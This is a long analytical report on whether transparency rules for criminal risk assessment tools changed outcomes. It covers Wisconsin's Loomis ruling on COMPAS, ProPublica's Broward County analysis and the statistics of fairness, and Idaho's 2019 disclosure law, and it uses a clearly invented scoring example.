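# Did transparency rules for criminal risk assessment tools change what happened to people?

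## What the tools do and what a transparency rule can require

A risk assessment tool is a questionnaire or formula that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance that the person will miss court or reoffend. Criminal justice agencies have used such tools for nearly a century. In a December 2024 report on AI in criminal justice, the US Department of Justice concluded that every American state appears to use them in some form, and agencies in Canada and the Netherlands do too. Most are simple. Some add up a few points, many run a conventional regression, and a few of the newer ones use machine learning. The Justice Department report counts even the simple regressions as AI, and RAND's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) lists risk assessment among the activities that AI supports in criminal justice.

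From 2016 on, courts and legislatures began to attach conditions to the tools. Some ordered written warnings on the scores, some ordered agencies to publish the formula or test it, and some gave people the right to dispute a score. The argument for these rules is that a formula outsiders cannot examine may contain a mistake, and that mistake may cause someone to lose their liberty. It is an empirical question whether the rules caught such mistakes and whether judges, prison staff and probation officers then treated people differently.

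### Where officials use the scores

The first risk score usually comes soon after arrest, when a judge must choose between release with few or no conditions, supervised release, bail and detention. A pretrial tool estimates how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again while the case is pending. *National Tools*, a survey from about 2019 and 2020 by the advocacy group Media Mobilizing Project, found that over 60% of the US population lived in a jurisdiction with such a tool. The most widespread, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), covered five states and another 59 counties.

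After a conviction, the judge may consider a reoffending score when choosing the sentence. Prison staff use scores to choose a facility, a housing unit and programs. The Department of Justice notes that these scores are an awkward fit for such decisions, because most prison tools estimate reoffending after release and few estimate misconduct inside. Scores also inform parole release and help parole and probation officers set the level of supervision, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a federal inventory of the tools. One extra point can therefore mean weeks in jail at one stage and an additional appointment each month at another.

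Who can see a score, and in how much detail, varies by place. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022), which sets the PSA's conditions of use, tells agencies to print a person's result on each of the nine factors, and all three scores, on every report. The Vermont Legislature lets only the state's pretrial services director and coordinators open the records behind an assessment for the first two years. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* describes a Kansas man, John Walls, who asked to see his assessment and received a cover page with his general scores. The Department of Justice warns that a person may not know that anyone used a tool, let alone which facts went into it.

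### How a point-score tool works

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment* divides the process into four steps. An official collects the facts, calculates the score, assigns the person a risk level and chooses a response to match that level. A fact's weight is the number of points the tool gives it. A cut-point is the score at which a person moves from one risk level to the next.

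The PSA needs little arithmetic. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the score for missing court uses four facts. A pending charge adds 1 point, any prior conviction adds 1, and a missed court date more than two years ago adds 1. One missed date within the past two years adds 2 points, and two or more add 4. The total, from 0 to 7, converts to a scale from 1 to 6.

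Now take an invented tool, smaller still, which no court uses. It has three facts.

| Fact about the person (invented tool) | Points |
|---|---|
| Has another charge pending | 1 |
| Missed a court date in the past two years | 2 |
| Is 22 or younger | 2 |

The total runs from 0 to 5, and the cut-point is 4. A pretrial officer recommends release for anyone with 3 points or fewer and a detention hearing for anyone with 4 or 5. Dana, who is also invented, is 30, has a charge pending and missed a court date last spring. Dana's total is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the officer recommends release.

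Suppose the technician who sets up the software enters 2 points for a pending charge where the manual has 1. Dana's total becomes 4, and she faces a detention hearing even though nothing about her has changed. The same happens to everyone who has a pending charge and exactly one of the other two facts. A person with only a pending charge goes from 1 point to 2 and stays below the cut-point. A person with all three facts gets 6 points on a scale that stops at 5, which may be the only visible sign of the error.

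Dana could check every answer on her form, find each one right, and still miss a mistyped weight in the software. To catch it, somebody has to know what the weight should be and compare it with the one the software uses. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research forbids agencies to score the PSA by hand, which is a sensible guard against errors in addition. But an automated system will also repeat a mistyped weight for every person it scores.

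Cut-points matter as much as weights. The Bureau of Justice Assistance acknowledges that there is relatively little empirical guidance on where to set them, and suggests that agencies consider how many high-risk people they have the resources to manage. If the county lowered its cut-point from 4 to 3, the change would have the same effect on Dana as the typing slip, without anyone making a mistake. The Department of Justice wants agencies to give decision-makers more than a category because a judge who sees only "higher risk" can't tell that the person is right at the cut-point.

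A score also describes a group. In a hypothetical example from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a score of 6 means that 60% of the people with that score in the tool's test data reoffended. The other 40% did not, and the score does not distinguish between the two groups.

### How researchers test a tool

Validation tests whether a tool's scores match what people later did, using data from the place that uses the tool. Suppose a tool's developers found that 40% of people in the higher risk level missed court. A county adopts the tool, follows 500 people it released at that level, and finds that 110 of them, or 22%, miss court. A judge in that county who assumes the developers' 40% would overestimate the risk as nearly twice what it is there.

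Crime, policing and law differ between places, so a tool that worked where its developers built it may do worse elsewhere. Yet the Department of Justice reports that agencies often use tools without any recent local validation. Some places do validate their tools. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, for example, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) tested the PSA across New Mexico's judicial districts for the state's courts.

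Even a careful local study is incomplete, because judges do not release everybody and nobody can observe whether a detained person would have missed court. The Media Mobilizing Project raises this objection to pretrial validation studies and adds that jurisdictions share no standard definition of "validation." A law that requires validation without specifying what it must include may result in a very limited study.

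Many validation studies rely on a figure called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, in a group of five people, the two who reoffended had scores of 4 and 2, and the three who did not had scores of 3, 3 and 1. The 4 is higher than all three scores in the other group, and the 2 is higher than only the 1. The person who reoffended therefore scored higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

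Real tools have similar scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, and 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on inconsistent predictions in these tools, cites 0.70 as the level at which researchers have called a tool adequate.

The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. Adding ten points to all five scores above would leave it at 0.67, even though every score would move relative to the cut-point. The AUC also doesn't depend on how rare the outcome is, but rarity strongly affects the chance that a person's high-risk flag is right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) considers a tool with an AUC of about 0.70 at three different outcome rates. About 70% of its high-risk flags are right when half of people go on to do what it predicts, about 25%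 when 10% do, and about 10% when 3% do. An agency could publish the same AUC in all three situations.

Differential prediction means that the same score corresponds to different reoffending rates in different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women each score 4 points, and 40 of the men and 25 of the women reoffend. A judge who detains everyone with 4 points then detains women at a level of risk at which men are released.

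A tool can pass that test and do badly on another. For example, a tool might flag 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, 60% of flagged people and 20% of unflagged people reoffend, so a flag means the same thing in each. But among people who don't reoffend, the tool flags 20 of 60 (33%) in group A and 8 of 72 (11%) in group B. The Department of Justice notes that, under realistic assumptions, it can be mathematically impossible to equalize several such measures at once. So a reviewer who calls a tool biased and an agency that calls it fair may both have calculated correctly, and a rule that requires a test for bias without naming the measure doesn't settle their disagreement.

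### Four kinds of rule

The lightest rule lets officials keep using the score but requires a written warning with it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court required one in 2016 for COMPAS, a commercial tool whose developer keeps its weights as a trade secret, according to the passage of the judgment quoted in *Layered Opacity* (2022). A warning like this gives Dana's judge a reason to doubt every score equally, right or wrong, but it doesn't reveal that the software has the wrong weight.

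A disclosure rule is a legal duty to publish a tool's factors, weights, data or validation studies. The Department of Justice goes further and advises agencies against using any tool whose core workings are hidden as a trade secret. If the weights are published, Dana's lawyer can add 1 and 2, get 3, and ask why Dana's report shows 4. The lawyer needs the report as well as the published manual, because the manual lists the correct weight and the error is in the software.

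A rule that requires validation or review makes someone responsible for checking the tool. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page, the state's Senate Bill 36 required each pretrial agency to validate its tool by July 1, 2021 and at least every three years after that, and to publish information about it. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the federal government to review, validate and publish PATTERN, the federal prison tool, every year, according to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm. A review counts as independent when outsiders get the code, data and records, beyond what the agency publishes. A validation that only measured the AUC might miss Dana's problem, because one extra point on one fact might barely change it. A reviewer who recalculated the scores from the raw records would see the mismatch at once.

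A challenge right is a person's legal right to see how officials calculated that person's risk score and to dispute it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a statement with more than a hundred signatories, urges jurisdictions not to use these tools. If a court does use one, the signatories want defense counsel to inspect the specific inputs behind a client's score and to have a chance to contest any part of the calculation.

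John Walls had no statute of that kind and relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process. He had pleaded no contest to a criminal threat charge. The district court refused to show him the questions, answers and item scores behind his assessment, then put him on a closely supervised form of probation generally meant for people at moderate or higher risk. According to Brookings, the Kansas Court of Appeals held that the refusal made it impossible for him to challenge the accuracy of the information. It vacated his sentence and sent the case back for a new one. Nobody had found an error in his score, and the ruling did not fix the tool for anyone else.

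### From a published formula to a different outcome

For any of these rules to change what happens to people, a series of things has to go right.

1. An agency publishes something about the tool or opens it to outsiders.
2. Someone competent examines it.
3. The examiner finds a fault.
4. The operator corrects the fault.
5. Judges or other officials make different choices.
6. People get different treatment, such as fewer days in jail or lighter supervision.

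In Dana's county, the whole process might take an afternoon. A public defender recalculates the score from the published weights, the county repairs the software, and the judge sees a 3 and releases Dana. The process can also stop at any step. Perhaps nobody with the right skills ever reads the weights. An examiner may find that the tool is sound, which is a good result though nobody's treatment changes. The county may dispute a finding of error, or repair the software for new arrivals but leave people it has already misclassified in jail. Or the judge may never have relied much on the score, in which case repairing the software changes little beyond the score itself.

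That last possibility is hard to rule out. The Department of Justice finds only limited research on how officials use risk scores in their decisions, and notes that studies of the effects on communities typically lack the controls to separate a tool's influence from other trends. This report judges each case, from Wisconsin to the Netherlands, by how far it got along the chain. A jurisdiction that reached step 4 has a better tool, but may still not have changed what happened to the people it scored.

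A correction counts as evidence for a transparency rule only if the rule led someone to find the error. A disclosure law deserves credit if a defender spots a mistyped weight using a table that the law required the county to publish, but not if the county's software vendor notices it during a routine upgrade a month after the law takes effect. The PSA falls in between because its owner publishes the points by choice. If an outsider found an error in those tables, that would be evidence for openness but would not settle whether legislation was necessary. PATTERN is a clearer case, because the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes the correction of discrepancies that the agency's earlier review had documented.

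Often the record contains no challenges. The tool may be sound, people may not have used their right to challenge it, or they may have used it without anyone keeping a record. Without other evidence, a count of zero challenges supports no conclusion about either the tool or the right. An independent review that recalculated the scores and found them correct would suggest that the tool is sound. An unused right is more likely where people never learned that they had a score, or where their lawyers had a few minutes per client and no statistician to call. Challenges can also go unrecorded, because an objection at a bail hearing may end with a judge's remark that never appears in a database of appeal judgments. Walls's complaint is easy to find mainly because he appealed.

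## Wisconsin: written warnings on COMPAS scores

Eric Loomis, like John Walls, wanted to know how officials had arrived at his score, and he took the question to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. In July 2016, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the court upheld his sentence and allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but it required every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score to carry written warnings about the tool.

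### The score in Loomis's case

The case began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in February 2013. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car and charged him with five counts. Loomis said he had driven it only later that evening. He pleaded guilty to two of the less severe counts, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the judge could still weigh them at sentencing, a practice Wisconsin lawyers call reading in a charge.

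Loomis's presentence report, which gave the judge background on him before sentencing, included a COMPAS bar chart showing high risk on all three scales: pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report already contained a caution from the Department of Corrections that the scores were not meant to decide whether a person goes to prison or how harsh the sentence is.

The prosecutor cited the scores anyway as factors in deciding the appropriate sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk tools. Loomis received two consecutive terms totaling six years of confinement and five of supervision, according to the *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* by his lawyer, Michael Rosenberg (2015). The maximum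 was seventeen and a half years in prison.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, the psychologist David Thompson, testified that a judge looking at the bar chart doesn't know which population COMPAS compared the person with, or even which state that population comes from. Horne answered that the sentence would have been exactly the same if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

### A formula with the numbers left out

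Northpointe, which developed COMPAS and now operates as equivant, sells it as a system for assessing both risks and needs, such as drug treatment or job training. Wisconsin bought it in 2010. By August 2016, the state's prisons, probation service and juvenile corrections were using it, along with more than 45 county jurisdictions, according to *Responses to Study Committee's Questions* (Jackson, 2016), a Department of Corrections memo for state legislators. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016), a law journal article on the case, puts the state's contract at $1,765,334.

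The main questionnaire has 137 questions, which staff fill in from criminal records, an interview and the person's own answers. Outsiders have had trouble establishing how many of those answers affect the scores. *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner, Suk Gersen and colleagues, 2020) cites the company as saying that its risk assessment uses only six inputs, while the full assessment of risks and needs uses all 137.

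Northpointe publishes the general form of its formula. Freeman quotes the version for violent reoffending from the company's guide for practitioners. It multiplies a person's age, age at arrest, history of violence, vocational education and history of noncompliance each by a weight, then adds the results. The arithmetic is the same kind as in Dana's county, but the guide gives the letter "w" instead of a number for each weight.

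The software then converts the total into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a norm group, a large set of people assessed earlier. A score of 1 means the total is in the lowest tenth of that group, and 10 means the highest tenth. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The score depends on the norm group as well as the weights, so the same total could be a 5 against one group and a 7 against another.

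Loomis argued that this violated due process because he could not check whether the score was accurate, the score described a group when he had a right to an individualized sentence, and COMPAS took his gender into account.

On accuracy, the court accepted that Loomis could not see how the tool calculates risk, but reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, including a count of 12 earlier arrests. The justices distinguished earlier cases in which a judge had read material that the defendant never saw, because Loomis and Horne had the same COMPAS report. Freeman replies that the Wisconsin precedent asked whether a defendant has the means to discover misinformation, and that nobody can do this without the formula. Freeman's argument is stronger, at least for errors in the software, because Loomis, like Dana, could have confirmed every answer on his form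 without learning whether the computer used the right weights.

The court ruled on Loomis's gender claim without settling how COMPAS used gender. The state's lawyers said the tool asked men and women the same questions and then compared each person with a norm group of the same gender. Loomis's side said it might count gender as a separate risk factor. The justices held that using gender made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available." Northpointe had asked to file a brief explaining its product, but the court had refused over her dissent.

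### Three limits and five warnings

The court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score as one factor among several. A judge may use it to find low-risk people to divert from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and set the terms of that supervision. A judge may not use it to determine whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can stay in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

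In addition, the presentence report must list these limits and warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk people but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
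- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and agencies must keep monitoring such tools and updating their norms as populations change.
- COMPAS was meant for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and its developers did not design it for sentencing.

It isn't obvious how a judge could follow the limits, because deciding that somebody is too risky for supervision in the community often amounts to deciding on prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. In ProPublica's report on the ruling, the law professor Christopher Slobogin praised the opinion as unusually sophisticated and said that, other things being equal, a high score will make a person much less likely to avoid prison.

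The warning about the national sample was partly out of date when the court ordered it. On January 25, 2016, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections began comparing newly assessed adults with Wisconsin groups, the largest of which contained 76,776 assessments. It had previously used Northpointe's national norm groups, which consisted of people in New York, Virginia, Wyoming, Michigan, Massachusetts and California. The department described the change in *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), an internal notice from that January that EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, obtained through a public records request. The department did not rescore anyone it had already assessed, so the warning remained accurate for Loomis.

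The rest of that warning still applied, because norming a tool does not validate it. A norm group determines which tenth a person's total falls into, but choosing a better group does not test whether people in the top tenth reoffend more often. The new norms improved the tool, but the department made them six months before the ruling, so the warnings did not cause the change. The justices said that someone should regularly update the warnings as new data arrived, but they did not say who.

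The warnings also don't cover uses of the score outside sentencing. They attach to presentence reports, and Loomis had not challenged any other use of COMPAS. Jackson's memo, from the month after the ruling, describes several other uses. Prison staff consider the score when they choose people for work release. A reentry program for people with serious mental illness admits only those with a moderate or high score, so a low score could keep someone out of treatment.

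### ProPublica's analysis of Florida scores

Seven weeks before the ruling, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, which the court cited in support of its concern about race. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the reporters chose Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. They asked the sheriff's office for the scores and, without relying on any rule about risk assessment tools, received them for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014.

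The reporters kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth, and in a check of 400 cases they found errors in just under 4%. They then looked for new charges within two years, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets. That produced 7,214 people with enough follow-up. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These percentages come from its published counts:

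| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Had a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Of those with medium or high scores, had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Of those with low scores, had a new arrest | 35% | 29% |
| Of those with no new arrest, had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, had a low score | 28% | 48% |

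ProPublica emphasized errors in the scores. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. Overall, only 20% of the people flagged for violent crime went on to commit a violent offense.

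Northpointe disputed the analysis and said its software was unbiased. As Freeman recounts, its published reply claimed "accuracy equity," meaning that the tool ranks people equally well in each group, and "predictive parity," meaning that a high score is correct about equally often in each. ProPublica's own figures largely support both claims. A measure of ranking close to the AUC was 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants, and a medium or high score was correct 63% and 59% of the time, respectively. ProPublica stood by its findings and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

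The two findings are compatible, and a little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the share of a group that has a new arrest, *v* the share of flagged people who do, and *t* the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had flagged. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *ptN*. Since those are a fraction *v* of all the flags, it wrongly flags *ptN*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

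false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × *t*

Suppose a tool has the same *v* (61%) and *t* (63%) for both groups, which are COMPAS's figures for the whole Broward sample. Black defendants have a *p* of 51% and white defendants 39%, so the formula gives false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. The difference in arrest rates alone produces this 16-point gap, compared with 21 points in the real data. When the underlying rates differ, a tool cannot have both equally reliable flags and equal error rates of both kinds unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

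This accounts for most of ProPublica's gap, but the gap is still harmful because a larger share of Black defendants get a high score and are not arrested again. The formula takes the arrest rates as given. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, then 51% overstates how much more often they offend, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce the difference.

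*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica's journalists applied their two-year cutoff to people without new arrests but not to people with them. As a result, the dataset contains too many people with new arrests, and the rearrest rates of 51% and 39% are both too high. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates, because ProPublica calculated each one either only among people who were rearrested or only among people who were not.

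The role of age in the scores is also disputed. ProPublica ran a regression that held criminal history, age and other facts constant, and found Black defendants 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. The regression grouped people into three broad age bands, although age was the strongest predictor of a high score. Statisticians who later tried to reconstruct the formula argued that COMPAS scores fall with age along a curve, and that handling age crudely in a regression can make its effect look like an effect of race. The company disputed their reconstruction. Publishing the formula's weights would have settled much of this dispute.

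The Broward data partly support the Wisconsin justices on gender. The county did not use Northpointe's separate test for women. Among people with high scores, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, so a judge who ignored gender would have overestimated the women's risk.

None of these figures required the secret weights. Scores and later arrests are enough to test how a tool performs across a population, and both were available under an ordinary records law. The weights matter for Loomis's question of whether the software had scored him correctly.

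### Whether sentences changed

No published study appears to compare Wisconsin sentences before and after July 2016, so the average effect of the warnings is unknown. The available evidence comes from weaker sources.

In Loomis's own case, the presentence report cautioned Judge Horne in 2013 against using the score to decide on prison, but he still named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took the caution as evidence that Horne had known the score's limits, and concluded that he gave it little or no weight. According to Rosenberg's brief, the state's court of appeals had found that he did rely on it. If the score made no difference, as Horne later said, a better warning would have made none either. But if the court of appeals was right, he relied on the score after reading a warning against doing so.

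In *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, a University of Chicago undergraduate thesis, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) examined people who entered Wisconsin's adult prisons in 2019. High-risk people were more likely to return to prison, but people with higher COMPAS levels did not stay longer on average, and low-risk people tended to stay longer. Loudermilk Bhatia concludes that judges depart from the scores.

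The thesis cannot show that the warnings caused this, because it has no data from before the ruling. It also covers only people whom judges sent to prison, so it misses the choice between prison and probation, where the score mattered most to Loomis. The controls include age, race and marital status but not the seriousness of the crime, and a low-risk person who ends up in prison may well have committed a serious one. According to Jackson's memo, prison staff do their own COMPAS assessment within eight weeks of a person's arrival, so the risk level in the prison data may not be the one the judge saw. One lawyer whom Loudermilk Bhatia interviewed said that newer judges who took office around the pandemic relied heavily on the tools, which points in the opposite direction.

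Appeals are a poor guide as well, because in Wisconsin it is very hard to win an appeal by arguing that the judge relied on an improper factor. *State v. Alfonzo Morales* (Wisconsin Court of Appeals, 2025), which did not involve COMPAS, restated the test. The defendant must point to clear and convincing evidence in the transcript that the factor was the sole cause of a harsher sentence. The claim also fails if the judge's remark had a reasonable connection to a proper factor. Under that test, a sentence would probably be upheld if the judge mentioned a COMPAS score alongside a long criminal record.

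Courts elsewhere have mostly reached the same result as Wisconsin or avoided the question. Brenner and colleagues report that a Michigan appeals court allowed COMPAS at sentencing in 2019 because the tool's recommendation did not bind the judge. In 2018 the Iowa Supreme Court threw out two lower-court rulings against risk tools at sentencing. Loudermilk Bhatia reads one of the Iowa cases as a finding that such tools satisfy due process, but according to Brenner and colleagues the court did not decide that issue, for procedural reasons. A federal suit about COMPAS in Wisconsin parole decisions was still undecided in 2020. In the title of a post on its website, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the developer, equivant, wrote that the Wisconsin ruling "affirms the use of COMPAS in sentencing."

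The warnings do not seem to have led Wisconsin to replace COMPAS or test it promptly. A month after the ruling, Jackson told legislators that COMPAS "has been validated both internally and externally," without naming a Wisconsin study. The state was still using COMPAS in 2019, and in 2024 Loudermilk Bhatia was still calling for rigorous outside validation.

### Can a warning work without the formula?

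*State v. Loomis*, an unsigned comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that the warnings will fail. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about race does not learn how serious the questions are, and so cannot tell how far to discount the score. Most judges also lack the training to evaluate such a tool, and could not do so anyway because its workings are a trade secret. Legislatures and professional bodies encourage judges to use risk scores, and people tend to anchor on a number once they have seen it.

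The complaint that the warnings are vague is the most convincing, because the court had better information and left the numbers out of the warnings. Its opinion discusses a 2007 California study that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, and a 2010 study in which the tool's general reoffending scale met the conventional standard of 0.70 but its violence scale fell below it. The opinion also cites ProPublica's findings on race.

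Adding numbers to the warnings would not have fully solved the problem, because even careful readers can misread them. Freeman writes that 47.7% of white defendants with low scores reoffended. In ProPublica's data, 47.7% is the share of white reoffenders who had low scores. Among white defendants with low scores, 29% reoffended.

Freeman argues against the warnings mainly by citing automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer despite evidence that it is wrong. The evidence for this comes from general psychology, including an experiment in which people followed a malfunctioning robot during a fire drill. It makes the concern plausible, but none of it measures how judges use a risk score that comes with a warning.

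The court replied that judges routinely weigh imperfect evidence. The Department of Corrections expects its own staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, and the justices expected judges to use similar discretion. They also pointed out that the alternative is often intuition, which nobody has tested. The argument is fair, but it is weaker for COMPAS than for other evidence. Judges can question a witness they doubt, but they can only compare a doubtful COMPAS score with the rest of the file, and if the two disagree, they have no way to tell which is wrong.

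A different problem arises when the score agrees with the judge's own view, as it did in Loomis's case. Horne said the score reinforced what he had already concluded from Loomis's history. But according to Northpointe's guide, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history, so Horne may have counted the same arrests twice, once in the record and again in the score. None of the five warnings covers this.

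Freeman proposes that the state require Northpointe, as a condition of its contract, to give access to its source code either to defendants and their experts or to an impartial auditor. Freeman would also suspend the use of COMPAS at sentencing until researchers have studied it properly, but concedes that open code would not by itself remove racial bias. The Harvard comment suggests excluding tools with secret methods altogether.

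Justice Abrahamson made a more modest proposal, which would have required any judge who considers a risk score to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the person being sentenced. The majority asked judges only to name the other factors that support the sentence, which they can do without saying how much the score mattered. Abrahamson's rule would have given appeal courts an explanation to review and researchers a set of transcripts in which to look for the effect of the warnings.

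## Idaho and Illinois: legal rights to inspect and contest a score

Wisconsin's justices let Northpointe keep its weights secret but warned judges about the secrecy. In March 2019, Idaho's legislators voted to forbid such secrecy. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) describes the law, which took effect on July 1 of that year, as the first of its kind in any state. Illinois went further and gave defendants an explicit right to dispute a tool's validity. Illinois is also a better place to look for the effects of these rules, because defendants there can appeal their detention immediately and thousands have done so.

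### Idaho's three duties

The final text of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), now section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code, covers any pretrial process that scores facts about a person in order to make recommendations on bail or release. It imposes three duties:

1. Everything the builder used to build or validate the tool, along with later records and written policies on its use, must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing.
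2. Any party to a criminal case in which a court considered the tool, or an expert witness relied on it, may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score.
3. Nobody who builds or uses a tool may invoke trade secrets or other intellectual property to block a request for the records in the first item, in a criminal or a civil case.

The third duty would defeat the trade-secret claim that the Wisconsin court accepted for COMPAS, but only for tools used before trial, because the law doesn't cover sentencing tools. The second duty would help Dana most, because her lawyer could compare the calculation of her score with the manual, which the first duty makes public.

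All three depend on someone making a request. The law does not require a county to post anything online, validate its tool or correct a mistake, and it sets no penalty for refusing a request.

### The bias test that lawmakers removed

The Idaho Legislature started with a much stricter bill. It would have barred public bodies in the state from using a pretrial tool until formal testing had shown the tool to be "free of bias" against every class of people that state or federal law protects from discrimination. The public body would also have had to post the validation report on its website. "Free of bias" meant that the tool predicted successfully at the same rate for protected and unprotected groups, and that its errors were balanced between them.

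That definition may have been impossible to meet. If predicting successfully means that a high score is right equally often in each group, the bill combined requirements that the algebra in the COMPAS dispute shows are incompatible when groups miss court or get arrested at different rates. It would then have banned pretrial tools wherever those rates differed.

The bill's sponsor, Republican representative Greg Chaney, described what happened next in a legal news article that month, *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (Chaney, 2019). He wrote that the biggest pushback came when it emerged that nobody could show the tools were free of bias. According to Chaney, the tools' users, whom he does not name, "basically admitted" that the tools were probably biased and that the bill would therefore eliminate them. MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency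 for risk assessment tools* gives a milder account, in which opponents in committee asked whether a strict rule would stall efforts to release more people. Chaney told MuckRock that losing the tools would be better than using biased ones, but he accepted the compromise.

The only group Chaney names as an opponent of the bill is the Idaho Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, whose clients the bill was supposed to help. The association cited an agreement with the state Supreme Court and the Idaho Criminal Justice Commission to seek legislation in 2020 that would expand the tools statewide. Chaney, who opposed that legislation, says it would also have ended the constitutional right to bail.

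John Arnold, whose philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA, the most widely used tool, supported the bill and agreed that such tools should not be black boxes. He predicted that private companies might leave the market if they could not protect their formulas, and said that charities should then build open tools instead. The bill posed little risk to Arnold Ventures, which makes the PSA's point values freely available. The House passed the amended bill by 66 votes to 2 and the Senate by 33 to 0.

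The amendments also gave defendants the right to review the calculations behind their own scores, and extended the ban on trade-secret claims beyond criminal cases. But the original bill had required each agency to prove its tool was fair before using it, and the final law left that work to any outsider who wanted to do it. Chaney hoped that watchdogs would expose any bias they found. Michael Ekstrand, a professor at Boise State University, had already told the House committee that he was keen to study the tools if he could get the data.

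### How much was secret in Ada County

Idaho's law applied to tools like the Idaho Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, which KTVB's *Predicting risk* described in late 2019 as used in Ada County, which includes Boise. Staff from the sheriff's office interview most people at the jail, usually within 24 hours of arrest, and score their answers to eight questions. One asks whether the person is already under supervision, and another whether they have missed court two or more times. The total score, from 0 to 14, puts the person in one of six risk levels. The judge receives the report before setting bond, and lawyers on both sides cite it.

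The county adapted the tool from Virginia's and began using it in February 2019, then switched to a revised version on November 1. The earlier version asked about employment over the past two years, and the new one asks only whether the person had a job when arrested. The Ada County Sheriff's Office reported about 5,700 assessments in those months and said that 91% of the people released had committed no new crimes before their cases ended. That figure doesn't show whether the tool works, because it combines people with all scores and would be the same if the same people had been released with scores assigned at random.

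People could already examine the Virginia tool that Ada County had copied without a new law, because very little about its design was secret. *Pretrial Assessments Bias and Disparities*, a list from the national association of pretrial agencies (NAPSA), reports that a 2016 validation of Virginia's tool identified no bias or disparities by race or gender. *Validation of the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument–Revised in Palm Beach County* (Copp, Blomberg and colleagues, 2019) tested the revised version in Florida, including for predictive bias.

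In *House Bill 118*, an analysis for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, Haunschild (2019) said that some Idaho counties did not make the information behind their tools readily available. Chaney believed that 33 of the state's 44 counties used some kind of tool. Each county had made its own choice, so Chaney could find little about the tools.

Those local choices can change a score. Canyon County, next to Ada, had used Virginia's tool since 2009 with one change to how it handles missed court dates. A lawyer who recalculated a Canyon County score from Virginia's manual could get a different total and would need the county's own documents to know which was right.

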